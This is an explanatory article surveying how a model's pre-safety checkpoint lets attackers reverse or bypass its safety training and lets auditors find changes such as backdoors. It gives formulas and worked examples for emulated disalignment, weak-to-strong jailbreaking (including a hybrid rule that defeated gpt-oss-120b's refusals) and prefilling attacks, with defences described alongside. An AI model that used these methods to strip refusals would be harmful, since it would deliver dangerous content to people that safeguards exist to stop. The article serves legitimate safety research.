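# Using a Model's Pre-Safety Checkpoint to Attack or Audit Its Safety Training

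## The pre-safety checkpoint and what it gives an attacker or an auditor

To make a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude, a developer first trains a neural network to predict text, then to follow instructions and, along the way, to refuse harmful requests. Engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, throughout this process, and the chat model is the last one. A *pre-safety checkpoint* is any checkpoint saved before a given round of safety training. The *tuned model* is the version that has received that training, and the two together make a *model pair*.

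Anyone who has both the pre-safety checkpoint and the safety-trained model can use *model diffing*, which means comparing a model before and after training to find out what the training changed. An attacker can use the comparison to undo or bypass the safety training, and an auditor can use it to look for hidden behaviour such as a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

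### How developers make a chat model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so they make a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. In the first, pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, so that it gives a higher probability to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The network then trains on another 100 billion tokens, selected for mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. The result is a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict text and has not yet had any instruction or safety training.

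The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards good answers, in Olmo's case mostly answers that a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first phase took about 47 days and the second about nine, on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. Most of the computing time therefore goes into the base model, which presumably already holds most of the knowledge.

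Safety training has no fixed place in this sequence. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, distinguish instruct models, which can hold a conversation, from chat models, which have been further tuned to avoid harmful topics. They warn that developers use the two terms interchangeably, partly because developers often merge the two kinds of tuning. Olmo 3 merges them, so *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) had to remove every row derived from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and every reply that opened with a refusal, before using Olmo's SFT data as general instruction data.

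*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint from each training stage on the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the SFT checkpoint 3.0%. DPO raised the rate, and RL then partly reversed the increase, leaving the final Instruct model at 3.9%. Someone who assumed that safety training comes last and used the SFT checkpoint as the pre-safety model would therefore have picked the safest model in the chain.

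### Three kinds of pre-safety checkpoint

The base model is the pre-safety checkpoint that outsiders can most often get, but it is also the furthest from the tuned model. The two differ in conversational format, tone, whether they stop when the answer is complete, and much else besides refusals. A comparison between them picks up all of these differences.

A *helpful-only* model follows even harmful instructions because it lacks the training to refuse them. Developers use such models to find out how dangerous a system would be if its safeguards failed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, the testing report that accompanied the release, refers to a helpful-only version in an evaluation of automated influence campaigns. Outsiders can approximate such a model by removing the refusals from a safety-tuned one. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group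 FAR.AI, offers two methods, training the model further so that it stops refusing and suppressing the internal signals associated with refusing. The resulting model is derived from the safety-tuned one, so it is only a substitute for a real pre-safety checkpoint.

A pre-safety checkpoint can also be an instruction-tuned model that lacks the defence in question, though it may converse well and even refuse some requests. One example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers tuned on instructions without safety guidelines, and which is an ancestor of the safety-trained model Beaver. Another is a model saved just before *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or data. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts both base models and models like Alpaca as pre-safety models. That is reasonable for its attack, which reverses safety training by combining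 two models' output probabilities. The distinction matters more to an auditor, because comparing two models that differ only by one defence shows the effect of that defence, while a comparison that starts from the base model shows the combined effect of all later training.

### What the comparison consists of

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) asked the Olmo 3 base model "How can I kill a Python process?", which means how to stop a running program. They asked eight times. The model never refused, and the answer printed in the paper names a suitable function. Suppose a tuned version of the model refuses because its training has tied the word "kill" to refusal. Someone who saw only the refusal couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had learned to withhold it, but the base model's answer shows that it had learned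 to withhold it.

The attacker or auditor uses the base model as an *oracle*, a model consulted for an answer they could not otherwise get. Here the answer is what the tuned model would have done without safety training. It is approximate because the base model differs from the tuned one in more than safety. A *reference model* is a model whose outputs or internal states an attack or audit compares with another model's, or tries to match.

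Comparing the two models' token probabilities gives more detail than comparing the text they produce. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks the next token from that distribution. Suppose that after some question the pre-safety checkpoint gives probability 0.6 to "Sure" and 0.4 to "Sorry", while the tuned model gives 0.1 and 0.9. The *log-probability ratio* is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a text to the pre-safety checkpoint's. It is positive for "Sorry", which training made more likely (log(0.9/0.4), about 0.81), and negative for "Sure", which training made less likely (log(0.1/0.6), about −1.79).

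*KL divergence* measures how far one whole distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

With the tuned model as P and the checkpoint as Q, the KL divergence is the average log-probability ratio over text that the tuned model would produce. In the example it is 0.1 × (−1.79) + 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.55. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.75, so the order matters. Wang and colleagues used KL divergence to locate what reinforcement learning on mathematics had changed in two base models. It peaked in the first two tokens of the response and stayed small afterwards. Many developers also use KL divergence during training. They reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty for its divergence from the model they started with, which keeps the two fairly close.

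Anyone who has the weight files for both models can also compare their internals. The *weight difference* is the tuned model's parameters minus those of its pre-safety checkpoint, which gives billions of numbers, one per parameter. *Activations*, or hidden states, are the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. Comparing them shows how the two versions represent the same sentence, even when both write the same reply.

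Two training methods recur in this field. *LoRA*, low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another's outputs or internal states.

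The usual score for an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the intended behaviour. A second model normally judges each attempt. Latif and colleagues used several judges and caution that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable, so 40% in one paper and 50% in another may not reflect a real difference.

### Four access situations

**Both versions are public.** This is common among open models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists ten chains of checkpoints that anyone can download without permission. Seven start from a base model and three from an instruction-tuned model. In one chain, the base model comes from the French company Mistral and the tuned model, Zephyr, from Hugging Face, so Hugging Face never controlled the base model. For Olmo 3, even partly trained base models are available. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026)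 uses versions from 10,000 to 700,000 steps into pretraining. With both sets of weights on their own machine, an attacker or outside auditor can compute every quantity described above as often as they like, unobserved. Zhou and colleagues point out that comparing probabilities token by token also requires a shared vocabulary, which models from one family normally have.

**Only the earlier version is public.** A company may tune a published base model privately and offer the result through a website or an API. An attacker then has the base model's weights but sees only the product's text, perhaps with a few token probabilities, and so cannot compute the weight difference. The attacker can still question the base model directly, develop prompts on it (or on their own tuned copy) to try on the product, and infer from the product's replies what the private training did. All of this depends on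 knowing which base model the company used. Blankvoort and Dingemanse's index records that for many assistants but lists others as unspecified or undisclosed.

For some models, only the tuned version is public. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no released base model. Attackers can still fine-tune such a model or suppress its refusals, since both methods need only the tuned weights. But they have no record of the model's earlier state, and any substitute, such as a smaller sibling's base model or a copy with the refusals removed, will differ from the real pre-safety checkpoint in unknown ways. Outside auditors have the same problem. If they find something odd in the model, they have no means of telling whether safety training put it there.

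**An insider or appointed auditor holds every checkpoint.** Only this position routinely gives access to helpful-only models and the versions between training stages, which lets an auditor date a behaviour to the stage that introduced it. Few outsiders have had this access. Apollo Research, which itself tests AI systems, complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and that testing it could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It asks for access equivalent to an employee's. Practice is moving that way. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.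 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

### The base-model baseline

Someone who has a base model and wants a harmful answer can ask the base model directly. An attack that uses both the base model and its safety-tuned version therefore matters only if it yields more than the base model alone, or if it works on a tuned model that the attacker does not have. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own attack. They call models from before safety training "already strong baselines" for harmful output, and they present their method as a way of using the tuned model to make the base model more harmful. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, given a malicious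 system prompt, produced harmful responses 21.3% of the time on average, while the tuned version, also with a malicious prompt, did so 2.1% of the time. An attack that raised the tuned model's rate from 2.1% to 15% would give someone with both models nothing new, because the base model already produces harmful responses more often than that.

The strength of the baseline varies a great deal. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three pairs to check whether a base model, which has had little or no refusal training, ever refuses.

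| Model | Refusals, base model | Refusals, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

The Qwen base model refuses almost as often as its tuned version. Peng and colleagues suggest that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add safety examples to it. Base models may also learn to refuse by imitating chatbots, since Wang and colleagues found well over a thousand documents with chatbot-style refusals in Olmo 3's training data. Developers can also produce the effect on purpose, and a base model trained that way is hardly "pre-safety". *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that inserting reflections on safety into pretraining cut the attack success rate against a base model from 9.89% to 1.01%.

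A low refusal rate does not guarantee useful answers either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Olmo 3 base model refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts (and 5.5% of safe ones), but only 27.3% of its responses to the unsafe prompts were harmful. Some of the rest went off topic. Even slight prompting changed the harmful share, which ranged from 0.1% to 56.5% depending on which first few tokens the researchers fixed for the response. An opening that made Olmo refuse more made Qwen base models refuse less. A fair baseline is therefore the base model with the best prompting the attacker could manage. A paper that compares its attack with a base model asked only once, with a plain prompt, is probably using too weak a baseline.

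Sometimes another public checkpoint from the same model family is more compliant than the base model. Latif and colleagues tested an Olmo 3 variant trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on general tasks. It gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model.

An attack that uses both checkpoints has more room to improve on the base model in competence than in compliance. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, had base models repair real software faults by continuing a text log of the work, with the first three steps supplied. The base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 37.7% of the tasks and the tuned version 74.0%, while the two versions of Qwen3.5-35B solved 34.2% and 49.4%. The gaps are rough because the base and tuned versions ran under different set-ups, but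 the base models clearly had trouble recovering from failed tests and finishing the job. An attacker who could combine the tuned model's competence with the base model's compliance would have something that neither model offers alone. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* scores attacks by multiplying a model's accuracy on dangerous questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, so an attack that removes every refusal but leaves the model incoherent gains nothing. Among Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the score after removal of the safeguards rose with size, so a successful attack is most dangerous on the largest models.

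## Reading and reversing safety training from output probabilities

Under the usual mathematical description of tuning, the log-probability ratio between the safety-tuned model and its pre-safety checkpoint equals the reward the developer trained the model to maximise, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Someone who has both models can therefore score any reply by how much the training encouraged it. They can also flip the sign of that score to generate replies the training discouraged, without training another model.

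### Recovering the reward

The derivation starts from reinforcement learning with the KL penalty described earlier. For a single prompt, such training looks for the distribution p over possible replies y that maximises

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p‖p_base).

Here r(y) is the reward, p_base gives the pre-safety checkpoint's probabilities (even if that checkpoint isn't a base model), and β sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the model would put all its probability on the reply with the highest reward, while a very large penalty would keep its probabilities almost the same as the checkpoint's.

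The best compromise between the two has an exact formula:

p\*(y) = p_base(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(p‖p\*).

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*. A fully trained model has therefore multiplied each reply's original probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, and the reward follows from the two models' probabilities:

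r(y) = β · log( p_tuned(y) / p_base(y) ) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so someone with both models can rank those replies by reward without seeing the reward function. They cannot compare replies to different prompts this way, because Z changes with the prompt.

Real training stops short of the optimum, and some tuned models never had an explicit reward, but the formula still holds in a weaker sense. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) explains that the scaled ratio is the reward for which the tuned model is exactly optimal, whatever the developer intended. This is true of any two models, so the algebra alone cannot establish that the ratio measures safety. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does by computing the ratio for pairs of replies to the same harmful questions, where human raters had preferred one reply and rejected the other.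 The safe replies scored higher in all four model families they tested.

### Reversing the sign

An attacker can now ask what model would result from training *against* this reward. Putting −α times the log-probability ratio in place of the scaled reward gives

p_reversed(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1+α) / p_tuned(y)^α,

where ∝ means "proportional to" and α sets the strength of the reversal. At α = 0 the formula gives back the pre-safety checkpoint. The right-hand side contains only the two models' probabilities, so the attacker can sample from the reversed model without creating it. Zhou and colleagues call the method *emulated disalignment*. (Auditors use the same formula to measure failure rates, and a similar reversal helps to recover deleted text, as later sections explain.)

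Suppose a reply consists of a single token, which either refuses or complies.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tuned model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability ratio | +1.15 | −2.64 |
| p_base² / p_tuned (α = 1) | 0.095 | 9.8 |
| Reversed model | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Safety training reduced the odds of compliance from 2.33 to 0.053, a factor of about 44. Reversal at α = 1 multiplies the base model's odds by the same factor, which makes the result more compliant than the base model. At α = 0.5, the reversed model would comply with probability 0.94.

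The same calculation suggests that a base model's own refusals offer limited protection. Suppose a base model refuses with probability 0.975, as the Qwen base model did in Peng and colleagues' tests. If tuning raises that to 0.999, reversal at α = 1 gives a 40% chance of compliance. If tuning raises it only to 0.98, the chance is 3%. The chance depends on how much tuning changed the odds of refusal, and those odds can differ greatly between two models that both refuse nearly everything.

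### What the token-by-token version loses

The formula applies to whole replies, but a language model generates one token at a time. Sampling whole replies exactly would require summing over every possible reply, which is infeasible. Zhou and colleagues instead apply the formula to the two models' next-token probabilities, rescale the results to add up to 1, pick a token and repeat.

When choosing a token, the token-by-token method doesn't account for how the models differ later in the reply. Suppose a reply can begin with token A or token B, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After A, the models assign the same probabilities to everything that follows. After B, their probabilities of refusing and complying are those in the table above. The token-by-token method picks B half the time, because both models give the first token the same probabilities. The exact formula would pick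 B about 91% of the time, because B leads to the reply that safety training suppressed most.

To choose each token exactly, the attacker would need to know how each candidate affects the rest of the reply. For this kind of problem, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a *value function*, which is the expected reward of the finished reply if the original model writes the remainder. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) analyses a related method that lacks a value function and scores unfinished replies with a reward model instead. It proves that this method corresponds to a different trained model at each length, so no single trained model would behave in the same way.

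In practice the approximation often works well. Hamidieh and colleagues used it to predict the result of training on a new reward by combining small Qwen3 models they had trained on different rewards. When the new reward was a mixture of the old ones, the combination achieved most of the gain from actual training, and its errors were often comparable to the difference between two training runs. But blending models is a milder change than pushing away from one, so the approximation may well be less accurate for reversing safety training.

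### How well emulated disalignment works

Zhou and colleagues tested emulated disalignment on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless queries from each of three datasets. Two automatic judges scored the replies. OpenAI's moderation tool received only the reply, while Llama Guard also received the query. Emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of the 48 combinations of model family, dataset, query type and judge.

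The comparison included a version of the attack that doesn't use the tuned model. It applies the same formula to two copies of the pre-safety checkpoint, one with a malicious system prompt and one with an instruction to be helpful and harmless. The second copy replaces the tuned model. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies.

| Pre-safety checkpoint and tuned model | Checkpoint, malicious prompt | Tuned model, malicious prompt | Contrast using the checkpoint alone | Full method |
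|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 and Vicuna | 19.5 | 5.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat | 21.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | 15.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca and Beaver | 27.4 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

For Llama-2, the full method beats the prompted base model by 15.7 points. The contrast without the tuned model gains 6.7 of those points, so the tuned model adds the other 9.0. Its contribution ranges from 5.6 points for Llama-1 to 10.1 for Mistral and Alpaca. The effect is real but much smaller than the increase from 2.1% for the tuned model to 37.0% for the attack.

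Better prompting shrinks the advantage further. When the researchers showed the base models five examples of harmful answers, those models alone matched the plain version of the attack. Adding the attack to the better-prompted base models raised the rate again. Showing five safe answers to the stand-in for the tuned model hardly helped. So the tuned model seems to contain information about what to avoid that a few examples can't supply, but an attacker who is good at prompting gains less from it than the table suggests.

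The averages also mix harmful and harmless queries. On the harmful queries, the Llama-2 figure rises from 32.1% for the prompted base model to 45.8% for the full method. On the harmless ones, it rises from 10.6% to 28.3%, so more than half of the overall improvement comes from harmful replies to innocent questions. In one published sample, the reply to a question about Thanksgiving turkeys is a hateful tirade. Zhou and colleagues think that the malicious system prompt produces a few harmful tokens at the start, after which the method treats the conversation as a harmful one. The attack did not rank first on five subsets, all of which involved harmful queries scored by the OpenAI tool. These judges detect offensive or policy-breaking text, which does not show that a reply would help someone carry out a dangerous task.

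Zhou and colleagues also claim that safer models become more harmful under reversal. To test this, they fine-tuned a starting model on a dataset of human preferences, then made a series of tuned models from it with different weights on the preferences. For most of the series, the safer the tuned model was, the more harmful its reversal. These reversed models were also more harmful than models trained directly to be harmful. The pattern did not hold at the strongest setting, where the reversed models gave brief replies with little harmful content and direct training produced much more harmful models. The researchers suspect that the token-by-token approximation fails there. Their claim is therefore fairly well supported in a controlled setting, except at the strongest setting, though the safety scores came from a reward model.

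### Limits of the method

**The ratio mixes the effects of safety training with those of other fine-tuning.** Reversing it therefore undoes the model's helpfulness and politeness along with its refusals. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which nearly all the divergence between base and chat models fell on discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, raising α made the models more harmful at first and then less so, as the text became repetitive and finally turned into meaningless symbols. Alpaca tolerated a much stronger reversal than the other checkpoints. It had already been trained to follow instructions, so comparing it with Beaver came closer to isolating the effect of safety training.

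**Small probabilities are noisy.** When both models give a token a near-zero probability, a tiny difference between them can produce a huge ratio. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the ratio in the opposite direction, to make a tuned model follow human preferences more closely. It keeps the text fluent by choosing only among tokens to which the tuned model gives a high probability. An attacker can't copy this safeguard directly, because the tuned model gives a low probability to the tokens the attacker wants.

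**The attacker needs both models' full output probabilities.** *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) notes that probability-based attacks may work less well when a company restricts what its API returns. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the top five probabilities, which some services have offered, would be enough.

The models must also share a vocabulary, but one does not have to be fine-tuned from the other. Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca all use the same vocabulary, so the researchers could swap tuned models between families. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies 42.2% of the time when paired with its own tuned version and 41.3% when paired with Vicuna, which comes from Llama-1. Withholding the original tuned or base model may therefore not prevent the attack if a compatible substitute exists.

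**The tested models all date from 2023.** The rise and fall with α also appeared in Llama-2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not seem to stop the attack. But base models now see many more chatbot conversations and refusals in pretraining, and tuned models go through much more reinforcement learning. Either change could alter the ratio, and we can't tell from the Llama-2 results in which direction.

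### Steering a large model with a small pair

An attacker may want the abilities of a large model whose pre-safety checkpoint nobody has published. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, estimate the effect of its safety training from two smaller models, one safe and one unsafe. At each step they compute

p_attack(t) ∝ p_large(t) · ( p_small-unsafe(t) / p_small-safe(t) )^α

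for every token t. The small pair supplies the correction and the large tuned model supplies most of the knowledge. If the "small" pair were in fact the large model's own pre-safety checkpoint and tuned version, then at α = 1 the tuned model's probabilities would cancel out and leave the pre-safety checkpoint. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking is thus an attempt to reconstruct the missing checkpoint's predictions. With α above 1, it goes past that checkpoint in the same way as emulated disalignment.

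The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of unsafe model. Suppose the large model complies with probability 0.02, and the small pair consists of the base and tuned models from the earlier example. The correction multiplies the large model's odds of compliance by 44, which raises its probability of complying to 0.48. If the attacker replaces the small base model with one fine-tuned to comply 98% of the time, the multiplier becomes 931 and the probability rises to 0.95.

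Zhao and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They attacked the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, using the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the replies were.

| Model | Attack success rate | GPT-4 harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned 13B, no attack | 1.3% | 1.05 |
| Tuned 70B, no attack | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Tuned 13B, guided by the 7B base model | 39.8% | 3.44 |
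| Tuned 70B, guided by the 7B base model | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Unsafe fine-tuned 7B alone | 96.5% | 3.47 |
| Tuned 13B, guided by the unsafe 7B | 99.4% | 3.84 |
| Tuned 70B, guided by the unsafe 7B | 99.2% | 4.07 |

The attack's success rate of over 99% depends on the fine-tuned guide. With an unaltered base model, which is the true pre-safety checkpoint, the attack succeeds less than half as often. That may be no better than asking the small base model directly. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), though that paper used a different benchmark and judge.

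The unsafe small model also complies 96.5% of the time on its own, so an attacker gains almost no compliance by adding the 70-billion-parameter model. The attacker may instead gain better answers, as the harm score rises from 3.47 to 4.07. Word overlap between the two models' answers was fairly low, so the large model was not simply copying the small one's words. Their answers were closer in meaning, with similarity between 0.79 and 0.87 on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

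The attack needs little computing power compared with fine-tuning the large model. Two 7-billion-parameter guides add about 20% to the computation needed to run the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1.3-billion-parameter guide reached a 74% success rate against it. The researchers also report near-perfect success on other model families, but those figures are weaker evidence because some of the models already complied with most of the requests. Before the attack, InternLM's 20-billion-parameter chat model complied with 92.1% of them and Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter model with 85%.

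### Weak-to-strong attacks on newer models

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) repeated the attack on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The unsafe guides were smaller public models that other people had modified not to refuse. The original method still worked on Llama, but its success rate stayed below 30% on gpt-oss-120b.

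Lu and colleagues suspected that noise in small probabilities was the cause. If the unsafe small model gives a token probability 0.001 and the safe one gives it 0.0001, the original formula makes that token ten times as likely in the large model, even if the difference is only noise. Adding the difference instead would raise the token's probability by only 0.0009. Addition is more stable, but the change can be too small to overcome a firm refusal. They therefore multiply when the correction makes a token less likely and add when it makes the token more likely. With this hybrid rule, the success rate on gpt-oss-120b rose to that of the unsafe guide.

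It rose only to the guide's rate, so again the attack makes sense only if the large model gives better answers than the guide. Mathematics answers are easier to check than answers to harmful questions, so the researchers tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to refuse mathematics problems. They guided it with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and a copy of that model trained to refuse in the same way. On medium-difficulty competition problems, the small model alone solved 37%, the attacked model 55% and the original 70-billion-parameter model 52%. On the hardest problems, the figures were 10%, 19% and 22%. The attack thus overcame the refusal training while keeping nearly all of the large model's skill.

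This is the best evidence that combining output probabilities can give an attacker something they could not get from either the compliant model or the tuned model alone. But it is an easy case, because the small pair differed only by a refusal habit like the one in the large model, whereas a base model and its chat version differ in dozens of ways. Each figure comes from 300 problems, so a three-point gap between the attacked model and the original is weak evidence of a real difference.

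### Where in a reply the two models differ

The ratio can vary over the course of a reply. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions, obtained a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5, and fed these answers token by token to the base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma. At each position they measured the KL divergence between the base and tuned models' next-token predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

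Two further experiments show that the first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama-2-chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers wrote such an opening for the base model and let it continue, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, so the base model could already continue a refusal. When they instead gave the tuned models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate rose from nearly zero to over 50% as the number of tokens increased. This is called a *prefilling attack*, and it needs no second model.

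This pattern helps explain why weak-to-strong jailbreaking works. Zhao and colleagues found the same decline in KL divergence between safe and unsafe Llama models. The small pair therefore strongly influences the opening words. After that, the two small models nearly agree, so their ratio approaches 1 and the large model writes the rest mostly by itself. In effect, the attack automatically chooses a good opening for each question. A fixed opening does worse. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing Llama-2 to begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time.

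Qi and colleagues argue that the training data doesn't teach models to stop partway through a harmful answer, because people who write example refusals refuse from the start. Reinforcement learning rarely teaches this either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what would come next.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training changes the opening of a response and leaves the rest nearly alone. Training raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the increase is proportional to 0.99. If it gives a later word 0.95, because the earlier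 words make a refusal obvious, the increase is proportional to only 0.05. The researchers measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens, for both refusals and harmful answers. But they levelled off around 0.5, whereas the theorem assumes values close to 1. At 0.5 the increase is still half its maximum, so the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

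Lyu and colleagues also show that protecting the opening of a reply would not be enough. When they inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal and let the model continue, the reply could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusing. The model generally tends to continue whatever the latest text suggests, and the opening is the most convenient place to exploit this.

### Penalising the tokens that the base model prefers

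A defender with both models can run the comparison in the other direction. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines *base-favoured tokens* as those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does at a given point in a reply, so their log-probability ratio is negative. In harmful contexts, the researchers counted about 45 of them at the first few positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in ordinary conversations. Their base model came from the Llama 3.1 release and their tuned model from Llama 3, so some of the differences may not be due to tuning.

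They then penalised these tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred them. This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks that supplied the first four tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Formally, this is emulated disalignment with the sign changed back, which moves the model further from its base version instead of back towards it.

Most of the base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training shifts a model's whole style and that this shift is incomplete later in the reply. The penalty may instead have made replies incoherent, and an incoherent reply is no more harmful than a refusal. It raised the KL divergence from the base model from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of a reply and from 0.5 to 6 later on, which are very large increases. Scores on general benchmarks mostly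 changed by one or two points, but many of these tests are multiple choice and would reveal little about damage to a long reply.

The penalty also requires running both models at once, so the researchers instead trained the tuned model to reproduce its effect. They tested the resulting model against prefilling attacks that supplied a longer harmful opening.

| Model | Success before | Success after |
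|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The first column suggests that newer models still had the problem in 2025, since the three more recent ones were far easier to attack than Llama-2. The defence helped all of them, but the attack still succeeded nearly half the time on the Qwen-2.5 model.

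### Safety training that reaches further into the reply

Some recent methods train a model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers, which changes where in the reply it differs from its pre-safety checkpoint. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its training produced high KL divergence from the base model throughout replies to safety-related prompts, and low divergence on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request first. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that gives the decision, and then faded.

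*ShallowDefend* also compared both versions with the original base model and found a quite different pattern. Both diverged sharply from it at the first token and stayed apart, because the base model starts answering at once while the other two start with an assessment. Someone with only the base model would have seen a large difference everywhere and could easily have mistaken a change of format for deep safety training. Finding the tokens where the safety decision takes place required the closer checkpoint.

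Training of this kind should make prefilling attacks harder, since there is no longer a single opening to replace. Whether it also hinders reversal is less clear, because anyone with both models can compute the ratio at every position, and deeper training gives them more positions where there is something to reverse. Lu and colleagues' results on gpt-oss-120b, whose safety training also involves reasoning, are the closest to a test. The multiplying rule stayed below 30% even when they applied it to the whole reply, but the hybrid rule matched the unsafe guide, so the multiplying rule's crude arithmetic was at least partly responsible for limiting the attack.

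## Subtracting and interpolating weights

Combining two models' output probabilities requires running both models for every token. Someone who has both sets of weights can instead do the arithmetic once on the weights and save the result as a single model. Developers use the same arithmetic to repair safety training that later fine-tuning has damaged.

### Three operations on the weight difference

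A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. For any one of them, let W_base be the pre-safety checkpoint's version and W_tuned the tuned model's version. The weight difference is

D = W_tuned − W_base.

Subtracting a share λ of the difference from the tuned model gives W_tuned − λD. Interpolating between the two models gives

(1 − α) · W_base + α · W_tuned = W_base + αD.

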